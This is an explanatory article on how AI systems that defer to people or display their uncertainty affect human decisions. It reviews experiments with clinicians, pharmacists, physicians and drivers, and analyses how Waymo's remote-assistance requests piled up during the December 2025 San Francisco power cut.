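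An earlier version of the paper suggested a third possibility, that finding the cases harder might have pushed clinicians from quick, intuitive judgement into slow analysis, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17).

### Four messages about a photograph

An older experiment found that telling people about a deferral helped them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind and heat often set the cameras off, and the animals can be distant or camouflaged.

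Their system used a real deferral rule. An ensemble gave each photograph a score, and the system deferred when the score fell in a range where people had previously been more accurate than the model. The rule deferred about 1% of photographs, which would cut the time needed to review a month's images from roughly 300 hours to three. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so most of the answers the rule withheld were right.

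Bondi and colleagues picked 80 deferred photographs so that the model was right on half of them. They recruited 198 people online, and each person judged 20 photographs under each of four messages.

| Message shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

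(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people only that the model had deferred worked best. It raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over no message, or about seven more correct answers in 200 photographs. Bondi and colleagues think that people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. In the earlier version of their paper, Jabbour and colleagues proposed almost the same mechanism as a cause of errors. Neither team measured it directly.

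Showing people the model's guess lowered their accuracy overall because the photographs that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model was right, 70% of people's unprompted answers already agreed with it, so few were left to correct, and accuracy rose by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, only 45% already agreed, so more people could be misled, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The model was right on half the photographs, so the net loss was 1.8 points. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure, and deferral by design selects cases that many people will be unsure about.

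An operator's general record can also be a misleading guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers were right on about 96% of all the photographs used to tune the rule, but people in the experiment were right on only 58% of the 80 deferred photographs when they were given no message. Part of the difference arises because the 80 were chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them, and the two groups were different people. Even so, an engineer who used the general figure would badly overestimate the team's accuracy.

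### One hidden answer, or one among several

In the Serengeti experiment, the model made one prediction per photograph. When the system withheld it, the screen showed nothing else from the model, so the notice could convey only that the picture was hard. In the clinicians' experiment, the model made three predictions per patient. For the 23 patients with a withheld prediction, 41 of the 69 predictions stayed visible, so clinicians could compare the condition that had no prediction with those that had one. Both of Jabbour and colleagues' main explanations depend on clinicians reading some meaning into a withheld prediction, and the availability account also requires other predictions to be visible.

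That seems the most plausible reason for the different results, but the experiments differ in other ways. Bondi and colleagues mixed photographs without a message among the rest, so their baseline came from people who knew they were working with an AI. The clinicians gave their baseline answers before anyone had mentioned an AI. Bondi and colleagues also compared the messages by accuracy, not by how many animals people missed. Half the photographs were empty, so a shift towards answering "no animal" could have left accuracy unchanged and gone unnoticed. They warn that their result is unlikely to hold across datasets, uses and levels of expertise, and suggest that more detailed information about the model's uncertainty might help. Other researchers have tried this with pharmacists, physicians and drivers.

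A second single-answer experiment found no effect from telling people that a model had deferred to them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes such as bear, boat and airplane. Some received photographs that a model had handed over because it predicted people would do better, and were told this. Others received the same kind of photographs without being told. Both groups did better than people given randomly chosen photographs, with no difference between the two, so the gain came from the choice of photographs. For single answers, the neutral assumption may therefore be roughly right or slightly pessimistic, at least with members of the public and no patient at stake.

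A hospital could hide every prediction for a patient whenever the model is unsure of any of them, which would make the several answers work more like a single one. In the respiratory failure cases, this would have hidden another 41 predictions. Most of them were correct, and correct predictions were what helped the clinicians. Whether hiding them is worthwhile depends on which explanation is right, because it would not help a clinician who reads every deferral as "probably absent".

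### Effects of deferring case after case

The neutral assumption can also fail because of the other cases in the queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that deferral methods pass on classes that were scarce in training far more often than common ones. In one set of chest X-rays, the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When three methods, including a successor to Mozannar and Sontag's rule, deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images in that class. A designer would want this if people are better than the model at the rare class, but it also means that rare cases make up a larger share of the images people see.

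To test the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to sort 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants judged smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when nine-tenths of their photographs showed smooth galaxies, 72% when half did and 79% when a tenth did. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell as their share rose. The photographs came from the same pools each time, so their difficulty can't explain the result.

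Research on airport screening and mammography would predict the reverse, because people who rarely see a target tend to miss it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a rough balance between the two answers and grew suspicious after a long run of the same answer. In the unbalanced groups, changes of answer were wrong more often after longer runs. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants received no feedback. A radiologist who knows that most women screened are healthy would be unlikely to expect an even split.

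People also won't necessarily do worst on the rare disease. If it were as uncommon among the chest X-rays tested as in training, it would make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred images, even though the model defers it so often. Most deferred images would still come from healthy patients, and if the pattern in the galaxy experiment held, people would raise more false alarms. Rare classes made up most of the deferred cases only in tests where the researchers had removed training examples of a class that was common in use. A hospital would be in that position if its records contained few examples of a disease that its own patients often have. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that deferred cases may be skewed towards some classes, but did not test whether a warning helps.

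Abstention may affect how people treat the answers a system does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. About half were told that their AI adviser gives advice only when its input is likely to help, and it returned "No advice available" on two decisions. The others always received advice. Everyone got a sound recommendation on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

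Among people who rated themselves highly on financial skill, 53% accepted the recommendation after experiencing abstention, compared with 38% of those who had always received advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 68% with abstention and 73% without. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the drop from 73% to 68% was not. Clinicians are trained and presumably confident, so this suggests they might be more likely to accept a system's advice if it sometimes abstains.

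The comparison is flawed, however, because when the abstaining adviser gave no advice, the other adviser recommended a different option even to people who had already picked one of the two good answers. Confident users may have lost patience with an adviser that contradicted sound choices, in which case the benefit came from removing irritating advice and not from abstention itself. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose the two abstentions at random and gave no feedback, so participants could not learn whether the abstentions were justified. In the respiratory failure study, where abstentions were nearly always justified, clinicians in the deferral group made correct treatment decisions on 83% of the conditions the model mostly got right, against 81% for those who saw every prediction. That difference is in the same direction but far too small to confirm the effect.

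## Pharmacists, physicians and drivers shown how unsure the system is

A system that is unsure of an answer can also give the answer and show how unsure it is. This avoids the risk that operators will read a meaning into withheld predictions, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have done. But the operator then has to use a percentage, a chart or a coloured map to decide whether to follow the system or override it. The goal is still appropriate reliance, but several studies have measured something easier, such as how much people trust the system or how fast they work.

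### Checking pills with a histogram

Before a medicine leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the prescribed pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 US pharmacists do this on screen by comparing a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference image, then accepting or rejecting the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from a neural network, and the order of the two blocks was randomized.

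Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pill matched on imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green ticks meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other half also saw a histogram. The network used Monte Carlo dropout, analysing each photograph 50 times with different units switched off, and the histogram showed the 50 probabilities it gave to the drug it had picked. A single green bar meant that all 50 were high and nearly the same, while a wide spread of colours meant that they differed.

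The network normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. Lester and colleagues chose images it got wrong more often, so that it identified only 79 of the 100 pills. In three of the other 21 cases, the bottle held the wrong drug, so the advice to reject it was right by luck. The advice was therefore right for 82 bottles and wrong for 18.

| Advice | Bottles | Correct decisions without AI | With advice only | With advice and histogram |
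|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: reject a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right: accept a correct drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong: accept a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong: reject a correct drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles, so they depend only on whether the drug was correct.)

Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists made the correct decision 94.2% of the time with advice only and 93.1% with the histogram, compared with 91.3% without AI. The histogram helped them resist wrong advice to reject a good bottle. But it also made them reject many more of the good bottles that the network had rightly told them to accept, and there were far more of these than good bottles it had wrongly told them to reject.

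Lester and colleagues consider the extra caution worthwhile because a needless second check does less harm than a wrong medicine. Whether it is depends on how rare misfilled bottles are, and they were very common in the trial. If 15 bottles in 1,000 were misfilled, the advice were always right and pharmacists responded as they did in the trial, adding the histogram would lead them to catch about 0.6 more misfilled bottles per 1,000 and needlessly reject about 50 more correctly filled ones. This is only a rough estimate, because pharmacists might well be less cautious with a more accurate system.

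Pharmacists decided faster with the histogram than with advice alone. They took 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3 when the network rightly advised rejection, and 7.6 instead of 9.3 when it wrongly advised rejection. When the network advised acceptance, the histogram group was faster by 0.3 seconds in one of the two situations and 1.9 in the other. Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster than they had been without any help, except when the network wrongly advised rejection.

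### What fifteen people per group can show

The trial's most quoted conclusion, that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists against advice to approve a misfilled bottle, rests on only two bottles. The 15 pharmacists in each group made 30 decisions about them, of which 25 were correct with the histogram and 23 without it. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points worse with the histogram to 27 points better. A trial would need about 560 such decisions per group, or 280 pharmacists judging two bottles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed.

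The histogram makes the conclusion even less plausible. Kim, Marshall and colleagues report in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) that it showed high confidence when the network approved a wrong drug, so it could not have alerted the pharmacists to those two bottles. If the histogram group really did better on them, the most likely reason is that seeing uncertainty displayed for other bottles had made these pharmacists more cautious in general.

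The trial provides more evidence about the common situations. Each group made 900 decisions when the network correctly advised acceptance, and the percentages work out to 53 needless rejections with the histogram and about seven without it. A few accidental clicks could not explain that gap, but one or two very cautious pharmacists could account for much of it.

The differences in speed are harder to interpret. Pharmacists in the histogram group were about 36 years old on average, compared with about 43 in the other group, and one had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but often fails to in groups of 15. Younger people tend to react faster, so age, rather than the display, may explain part of the gain.

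### Trust that fell after good advice

Kim and colleagues asked the same pharmacists to rate their trust in the network after each bottle. Average trust was 77 out of 100 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust at the end of the session was significantly higher with the histogram, but only on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

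Trust also changed from one bottle to the next. When the network approved a wrong drug, trust fell further among pharmacists with the histogram, presumably because they had just seen a confident mistake. When the network correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose in the group without the histogram and fell in the group with it. The histogram had shown a wide spread in 16 of those 22 cases. Pharmacists seem to have trusted the network less when it showed uncertainty, even when its advice was right. This is a problem for designers, because hiding the uncertainty would have preserved more of the pharmacists' trust.

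In a third paper from the trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track the pharmacists' eyes. The pharmacists looked at the histogram last in about half of the checks where it appeared. With the histogram, they also looked longer at the photograph of the filled bottle, for a median of 0.92 seconds against 0.80 with advice only. This suggests that the histogram prompted some real checking, which is hard to reconcile with the shorter decision times unless these pharmacists were quicker at everything else.

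### Accuracy on similar cases

Many products come with a single accuracy figure for the whole system. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which offers advice on designing AI for physicians, argues that this figure is of little use. It cites an experiment with 272 participants in which decisions improved when people saw the AI's record on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

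*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have reported the same experiment a year earlier. The participants were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They used facts such as age, education and working hours to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

To produce the record on similar cases, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI went wrong. The tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each person, participants saw how often the AI had been right about that person's group.

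| Shown to participants | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The overall accuracy figure indeed made little difference. But an ordinary confidence score did at least as well as the record on similar people, a result that the summary of the 2026 paper leaves out. The evidence for the record on similar people is also weaker than it looks, because Behzad and colleagues tested for significance against a group without AI that they recruited separately, not by random assignment. Among the randomly assigned groups, the record on similar people beat the bare prediction by 2.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance given the paper's standard errors.

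The AI made eight mistakes in the 40 cases, which Behzad and colleagues picked so that both signals were low for half of the mistakes and misleadingly high for the rest. When the signals were low, showing confidence cut the odds of people following the AI by 39%, and showing the record on similar people cut them by 45%. When the signals were high, people followed the wrong prediction more than if they had seen no signal. The odds rose 2.8-fold with confidence and 1.9-fold with the record. If 80 people in 100 would have followed the prediction without a signal, about 92 would follow it with a high confidence score and 88 with a good record on similar people.

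*Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the record as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In those cases, the record at best did less harm than the confidence score, and the difference was not significant.

The record on similar people has a further weakness for rare cases. Participants saw a figure such as 82.5% but not how many people it came from, so two right out of four and 200 right out of 400 would both appear as 50%. Most groups were probably large, because Behzad and colleagues had data on nearly 200,000 Californians. Adding the number of cases would be easy, and it would give the operator information that a confidence score leaves out.

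### Physicians who trusted more and read faster

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a display that shows where a model is unsure. Their network outlines the diseased area on MRI scans of the spine, which surgeons use to plan operations. A heat map laid over the scan marks the pixels where the network's prediction has high entropy.

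Nine physicians each assessed 30 outlines, half of them with the heat map. With the map, average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Duan and colleagues present both changes as benefits.

Neither result shows that the physicians relied on the outlines appropriately. The 30 outlines included ten good, ten middling and ten poor ones, but the paper reports only the average trust across all of them. If the map raised trust by 0.9 points on the 20 better outlines and left it unchanged on the ten poor ones, the average would rise by 0.6, and the physicians would distinguish the poor outlines from the rest more sharply than before. The average would also rise by 0.6 if trust rose by that amount on every outline, but then the physicians would trust the poor ones more too. Similarly, a shorter review may mean that physicians went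 straight to the doubtful areas, or that they stopped checking the rest.

The physicians' ratings of the outlines' quality also rose, from 3.4 to 3.7, although the map doesn't change the outlines. This suggests that the map had some general effect on how the outlines looked to them. Trust rose most among the junior physicians, who are probably the least able to spot a bad outline alone, though there were only three physicians at each level of seniority. Duan and colleagues did not ask the physicians to correct the outlines. Comparing corrections with the true extent of the disease would have answered the question directly.

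The map itself worked fairly well. It flagged the faulty region in four of the five worst outlines. When average uncertainty was below the limit that Duan and colleagues had set in advance, the outline was acceptable about 90% of the time. They suggest sending such outlines straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, but about one in ten would then be unreliable and carry no warning. The test may also overstate how well the map works, because the researchers excluded 90 of their original 300 patients, including 34 whose scans were distorted by metal and 18 with very small lesions. A network trained on few such images might get them wrong while reporting low uncertainty.

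### Needles and dots

Perhaps uncertainty displays help less than hoped because people find probabilities hard to read. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested this in two large online experiments, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Participants judged from short descriptions whether a person had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course.

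In the first experiment, 445 people worked with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction improved accuracy substantially. Adding the picture improved it slightly more, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty.

The second experiment tested four pictures on 600 people. Each picture showed either a single probability or a range, drawn as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that ranges would work better than single values, and that dots would show a range better than needles. They found no difference. On easy yes-or-no questions, at least, the format seems to matter less than whether the uncertainty is shown at all.

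The small gain probably overstates what a real system would achieve. To estimate the uncertainty of a prediction, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and looked at how the model's output varied. They then checked the result against the true answers before showing it to anyone, and say the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. The method would also be poor at detecting scarce data. Small alterations can change the prediction when a case lies near the border between two answers, but all 100 copies of a case far from anything in the training data may get the same confident answer.

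Nearly everyone in the first experiment would have done better by always following the AI. Only 2 of 150 people beat its accuracy when they saw the prediction alone, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw its uncertainty. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found a similar result with untrained people judging skin cancer. They were right in 53% of cases alone and 67% with AI advice, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People who have no information beyond what the model has can contribute little when its uncertainty is high. In the income experiment, the two groups that saw a confidence score or the record on similar people averaged slightly above the AI's 80% accuracy, but people in that experiment could almost match the AI to begin with.

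Pharmacists and physicians usually have knowledge that the model lacks, and this matters most for cases that were rare in its training data. The online experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a display could help an expert with a rare case, though they are better evidence of how people react to the number on the screen.

### Learning what a confidence score means

An operator who works with the same overconfident system for months may learn to discount its confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour an AI had judged more numerous, along with its confidence score, and said whether they thought the AI was right. The two colours were equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. After each answer, participants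 learned whether the AI had been right.

| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 rounds, people learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Many of those shown reversed scores failed to adjust. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

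Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If $c$ is the confidence on the screen and $v$ is the chance that the participant gives the AI of being right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes the score at face value has $b=0$ and $w=1$. The average participant started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so they read a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right and a score of 90% as 89%.

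Each surprise shifts both numbers. Baseline trust, $b$, changes by a learning rate times the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and $v$. Suppose the AI is 90% confident and wrong. The gap is −0.89, and with the learning rate of 0.46 that Li and Steyvers estimate for mistakes by the overconfident AI, $b$ falls from 0.60 to 0.19. The participant now reads a score of 50% as a 55% chance that the AI is right. By the end, $b$ in the overconfident AI group had fallen to −1.9, and participants read the same score as only a 13% chance.

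This is encouraging for systems that are consistently overconfident, but it offers little help with scarce data, because the participant learns one curve for all cases. Suppose, as in the earlier calibration example, that a model's predictions at 90% confidence are right for 92% of common cases and 52% of rare ones. Nearly all the feedback comes from common cases, so the operator will learn that 90% confidence means about 90% accuracy. To learn that the score is too high for rare cases, the operator would need to recognise them as a separate kind and see enough of them, but the operator rarely encounters them either.

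The experiment also made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong half the time, its score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and feedback was immediate. In hospitals, feedback is often indirect. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told 105 physicians that an AI had sorted patients with a fictitious disease by how well they would respond to a new drug. The sorting was worthless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both of the AI's groups. The physicians chose whom to treat and saw each outcome immediately.

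After 60 patients, they still believed the labels. They had treated 89% of the supposedly responsive patients and 56% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 and 51 out of 100, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. These physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct answer for both was zero.

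These physicians saw no uncertainty display, so the study doesn't contradict Li and Steyvers. The important difference is probably the feedback. Li and Steyvers's participants learned after every round whether the AI had been right. The physicians had to work this out by comparing recovery rates between groups, and they had left few patients untreated for comparison. Vinas and colleagues add that deferring to a classification is reasonable when one knows nothing about the disease, though that would justify the physicians' first decisions better than their final ratings.

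### Drivers with their eyes off the road

The pharmacists spent five to nine seconds on each bottle and had nothing else to watch. But in a car that drives itself part of the time, the driver may be reading a message when the automation reaches its limits. An uncertainty display can help by making the driver look up before an emergency.

In a 2013 simulator study by Helldin and colleagues, 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow in an automated car. Some saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope with the conditions. When they had to take control, these drivers did so faster on average than those without the display, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

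In the same year, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a symbol when the automation was unsure. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, than drivers without the symbol. They were also more aware of the situation and trusted the automation more. Safety improved in both studies, but trust rose in this one and fell in the other, which is another reason not to read much into the higher trust of the physicians with heat maps.

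In a 2019 study, Kunze and colleagues showed drivers the system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat combined with a number. Drivers looked at the road more when uncertainty was high and took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse at a secondary task. A display like this is meant to return drivers' attention to the road, but reading it also takes visual attention.

The drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study could safely look away because the display warned them in time. In such simulators, the experimenters decide when the display shows uncertainty. A real car may meet an object that was absent from its training data and still report high confidence. A driver who has learned to look up only when the display changes could then be worse off than one with no display. Behzad and colleagues found a similar effect in a desk-based task, where a high confidence score made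 people more likely to follow a wrong prediction. A simulator study could measure the danger by including some failures without warning and comparing takeover times with and without the display.

### Showing why the system is unsure

Almost none of these displays separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The spine heat maps show total entropy, and the income predictor's confidence score averages over many decision trees, so both mix the two kinds.

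The pharmacists' histogram came closest to distinguishing an ambiguous photograph from missing knowledge. In principle, a cluster of probabilities near 50% would suggest the photograph was ambiguous, and a split between 5% and 95% would suggest the system lacked knowledge. Lester and colleagues did not test whether any pharmacists made this distinction, and one participant told Kim and colleagues that the plot would be "a little bit too much" for people less comfortable with statistics.

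The same task would suit a proper test. The network was trained on between 3 and 12,105 photographs per drug. Researchers could retrain it with only a handful of photographs of some common drugs, whose pills pharmacists would still know well. They would then pick a second set of bottles from drugs with thousands of photographs, in which the pills happen to lie with the imprint face down. If they matched the two sets on total entropy, a single uncertainty score would not distinguish them.

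When the network has seen too few examples of a drug, the pharmacist can overrule it if the imprint is legible. When the imprint is hidden, the pharmacist can't be sure either and should open the bottle. One group of pharmacists would see only the score. Another would also see a reason, such as "few photographs of this drug in training" or "imprint not visible". A third would see the same reasons assigned at random, to check that any benefit comes from the information and not from having something extra to read.

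For each kind of bottle, the test should mainly measure how often pharmacists overrule wrong advice, overrule right advice and ask to see the pills. It should also include bottles on which the retrained network is confidently wrong. The network's 50 runs would agree on those bottles, so the histogram would look reassuring, and only a count of the training photographs could show the pharmacist that the network had been trained on very few of that drug.

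## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

An uncertainty display inside a car works only if someone is there to take the wheel. Robotaxis have no driver, so Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its cars send questions to remote staff. Two incidents within a month show how this can go wrong. In San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more questions than the staff could promptly answer. In Austin in January 2026, a car appropriately requested help with a school bus, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer.

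### Advice that a car can reject

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to the company's remote staff, whom Waymo calls agents. Software passes the request to a free agent certified for that kind of request. The agent looks at the scene, replies and is then free for another request. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents do not steer the cars or watch over them. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo gives the average time between request and reply as "a matter of seconds".

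The car stays in control throughout and can reject the reply. In one video Waymo cites, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car keeps trying to resolve the problem while it waits, and Waymo says cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). There was one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. A US team handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision.

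Data takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between the car and an agent at an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. These figures exclude the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene, which can be far longer.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's claim that its agents only advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. In his view, the safety of the car and the agent should be assessed together. Waymo replies that its software makes every real-time driving decision, and that an outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that its practices meet the industry's definition of remote assistance. That definition, which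 comes from an industry consortium, is a way to classify the agents' role and does not measure how often they are wrong.

### What Waymo has not made public

Waymo has not disclosed how a car decides to send a request, or whether its software estimates epistemic uncertainty. The letter says that a car may request more context "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so low confidence cannot be the only trigger.

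Some requests probably come from rules that engineers wrote for particular situations. Waymo describes its checks at unlit traffic lights as "confirmation protocols" from its early deployment, and it certifies agents separately for each type of request. Such rules can make up for scarce training data without an uncertainty signal, because engineers who know that their cars have encountered few unlit traffic lights can require a check at each one. But the rules cover only the situations that the engineers thought of. For other situations, a car needs a signal that detects unfamiliar scenes in general, and nobody outside Waymo can tell how good its signal is, if it has one.

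Waymo also withheld how often its cars ask for help and the share of requests in which an agent's reply changed what the car did. It called these figures trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs. That objection is reasonable, since a cautious car may send many questions it could have answered itself. The share of requests in which the reply changed the car's behavior would be more informative, because it would show how much the cars depend on people. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator wrote to, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to say how often their staff intervene.

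### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and the resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

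*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives more detail, using figures that Waymo had reported to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. However, a three-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one in these figures, and the city has no access to the durations.

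Some of the stops held up emergency crews. At about 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it before other units could get through. Another car stopped an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a public hearing in March that the same surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline.

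Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the fire crews were called out. Public reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so refusing new passengers did not quickly clear the streets. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the outage an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

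### Why the questions arrived together

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and a closed lane across town. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute. They will send eight requests a minute on average, and more than 20 in a minute only about once a week, so a company can plan how many staff it needs.

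An unfamiliar event removes this independence. The cars all run the same software, trained on the same data, so a situation that makes one uncertain will make the others uncertain too. If the lights go out and each car's chance of sending a request rises to 25% a minute, the 800 cars send 200 requests a minute instead of eight. Unlike ensemble members that share a mistake, the cars may cause a failure even when every request is justified, because they all depend on the same remote staff.

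Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how long agents took over each, so the following figures are only illustrative. If $N$ agents each take $s$ minutes per request, they clear $N/s$ requests a minute. When requests arrive at a higher rate $\lambda$, the number waiting after $t$ minutes and the delay for the next car in line are

$$Q=\Big(\lambda-\frac{N}{s}\Big)t,\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{Q}{N/s}.$$

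At 30 seconds per request, the team's 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. That is plenty on average, since Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and the agents could answer one request for every three miles. But if 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait more than four minutes. Even if requests then drop to 100 a minute, the queue takes another 15 minutes to clear.

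This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In fact, a car that is waiting at a junction doesn't reach the next one and so doesn't send another question. With only 800 cars, the queue therefore stops growing once the cars still moving send no more requests than the agents can answer. If each moving car sends a request every four minutes on average, the result depends heavily on how long agents take:

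| Agent's time per request | Replies per minute | Cars awaiting a reply | Wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 240 | 1.7 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 93 | 427 | 4.6 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 520 | 7.4 minutes |

Doubling the time per request makes the wait more than four times as long. Agents may well need more time during a blackout, because the scenes confuse people too. They must also answer requests from cars in other cities, and each agent can take only the kinds of request they are certified for.

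In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out further causes of delay. Some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, so a reply to one car might have been useless until another had moved. A queue that handles each car separately would not account for this, and Smith has seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. He also wonders whether mobile networks had failed. According to LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations.

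Deferral rules usually leave this problem out because they cover one case at a time. Chow's rule, for example, uses a fixed penalty for abstaining. Suppose a car has a 3% chance of misjudging a junction, and asking does 2% as much harm as a mistake when the reply takes five seconds. The car should ask. If the reply takes five minutes and the car is blocking an ambulance, asking might do 10% as much harm as a mistake, and the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go. A rule that suits a small fleet on a normal day can therefore be wrong for a large one in a blackout. Waymo acknowledged something close to this when it said it was refining its confirmation protocols to match its current scale.

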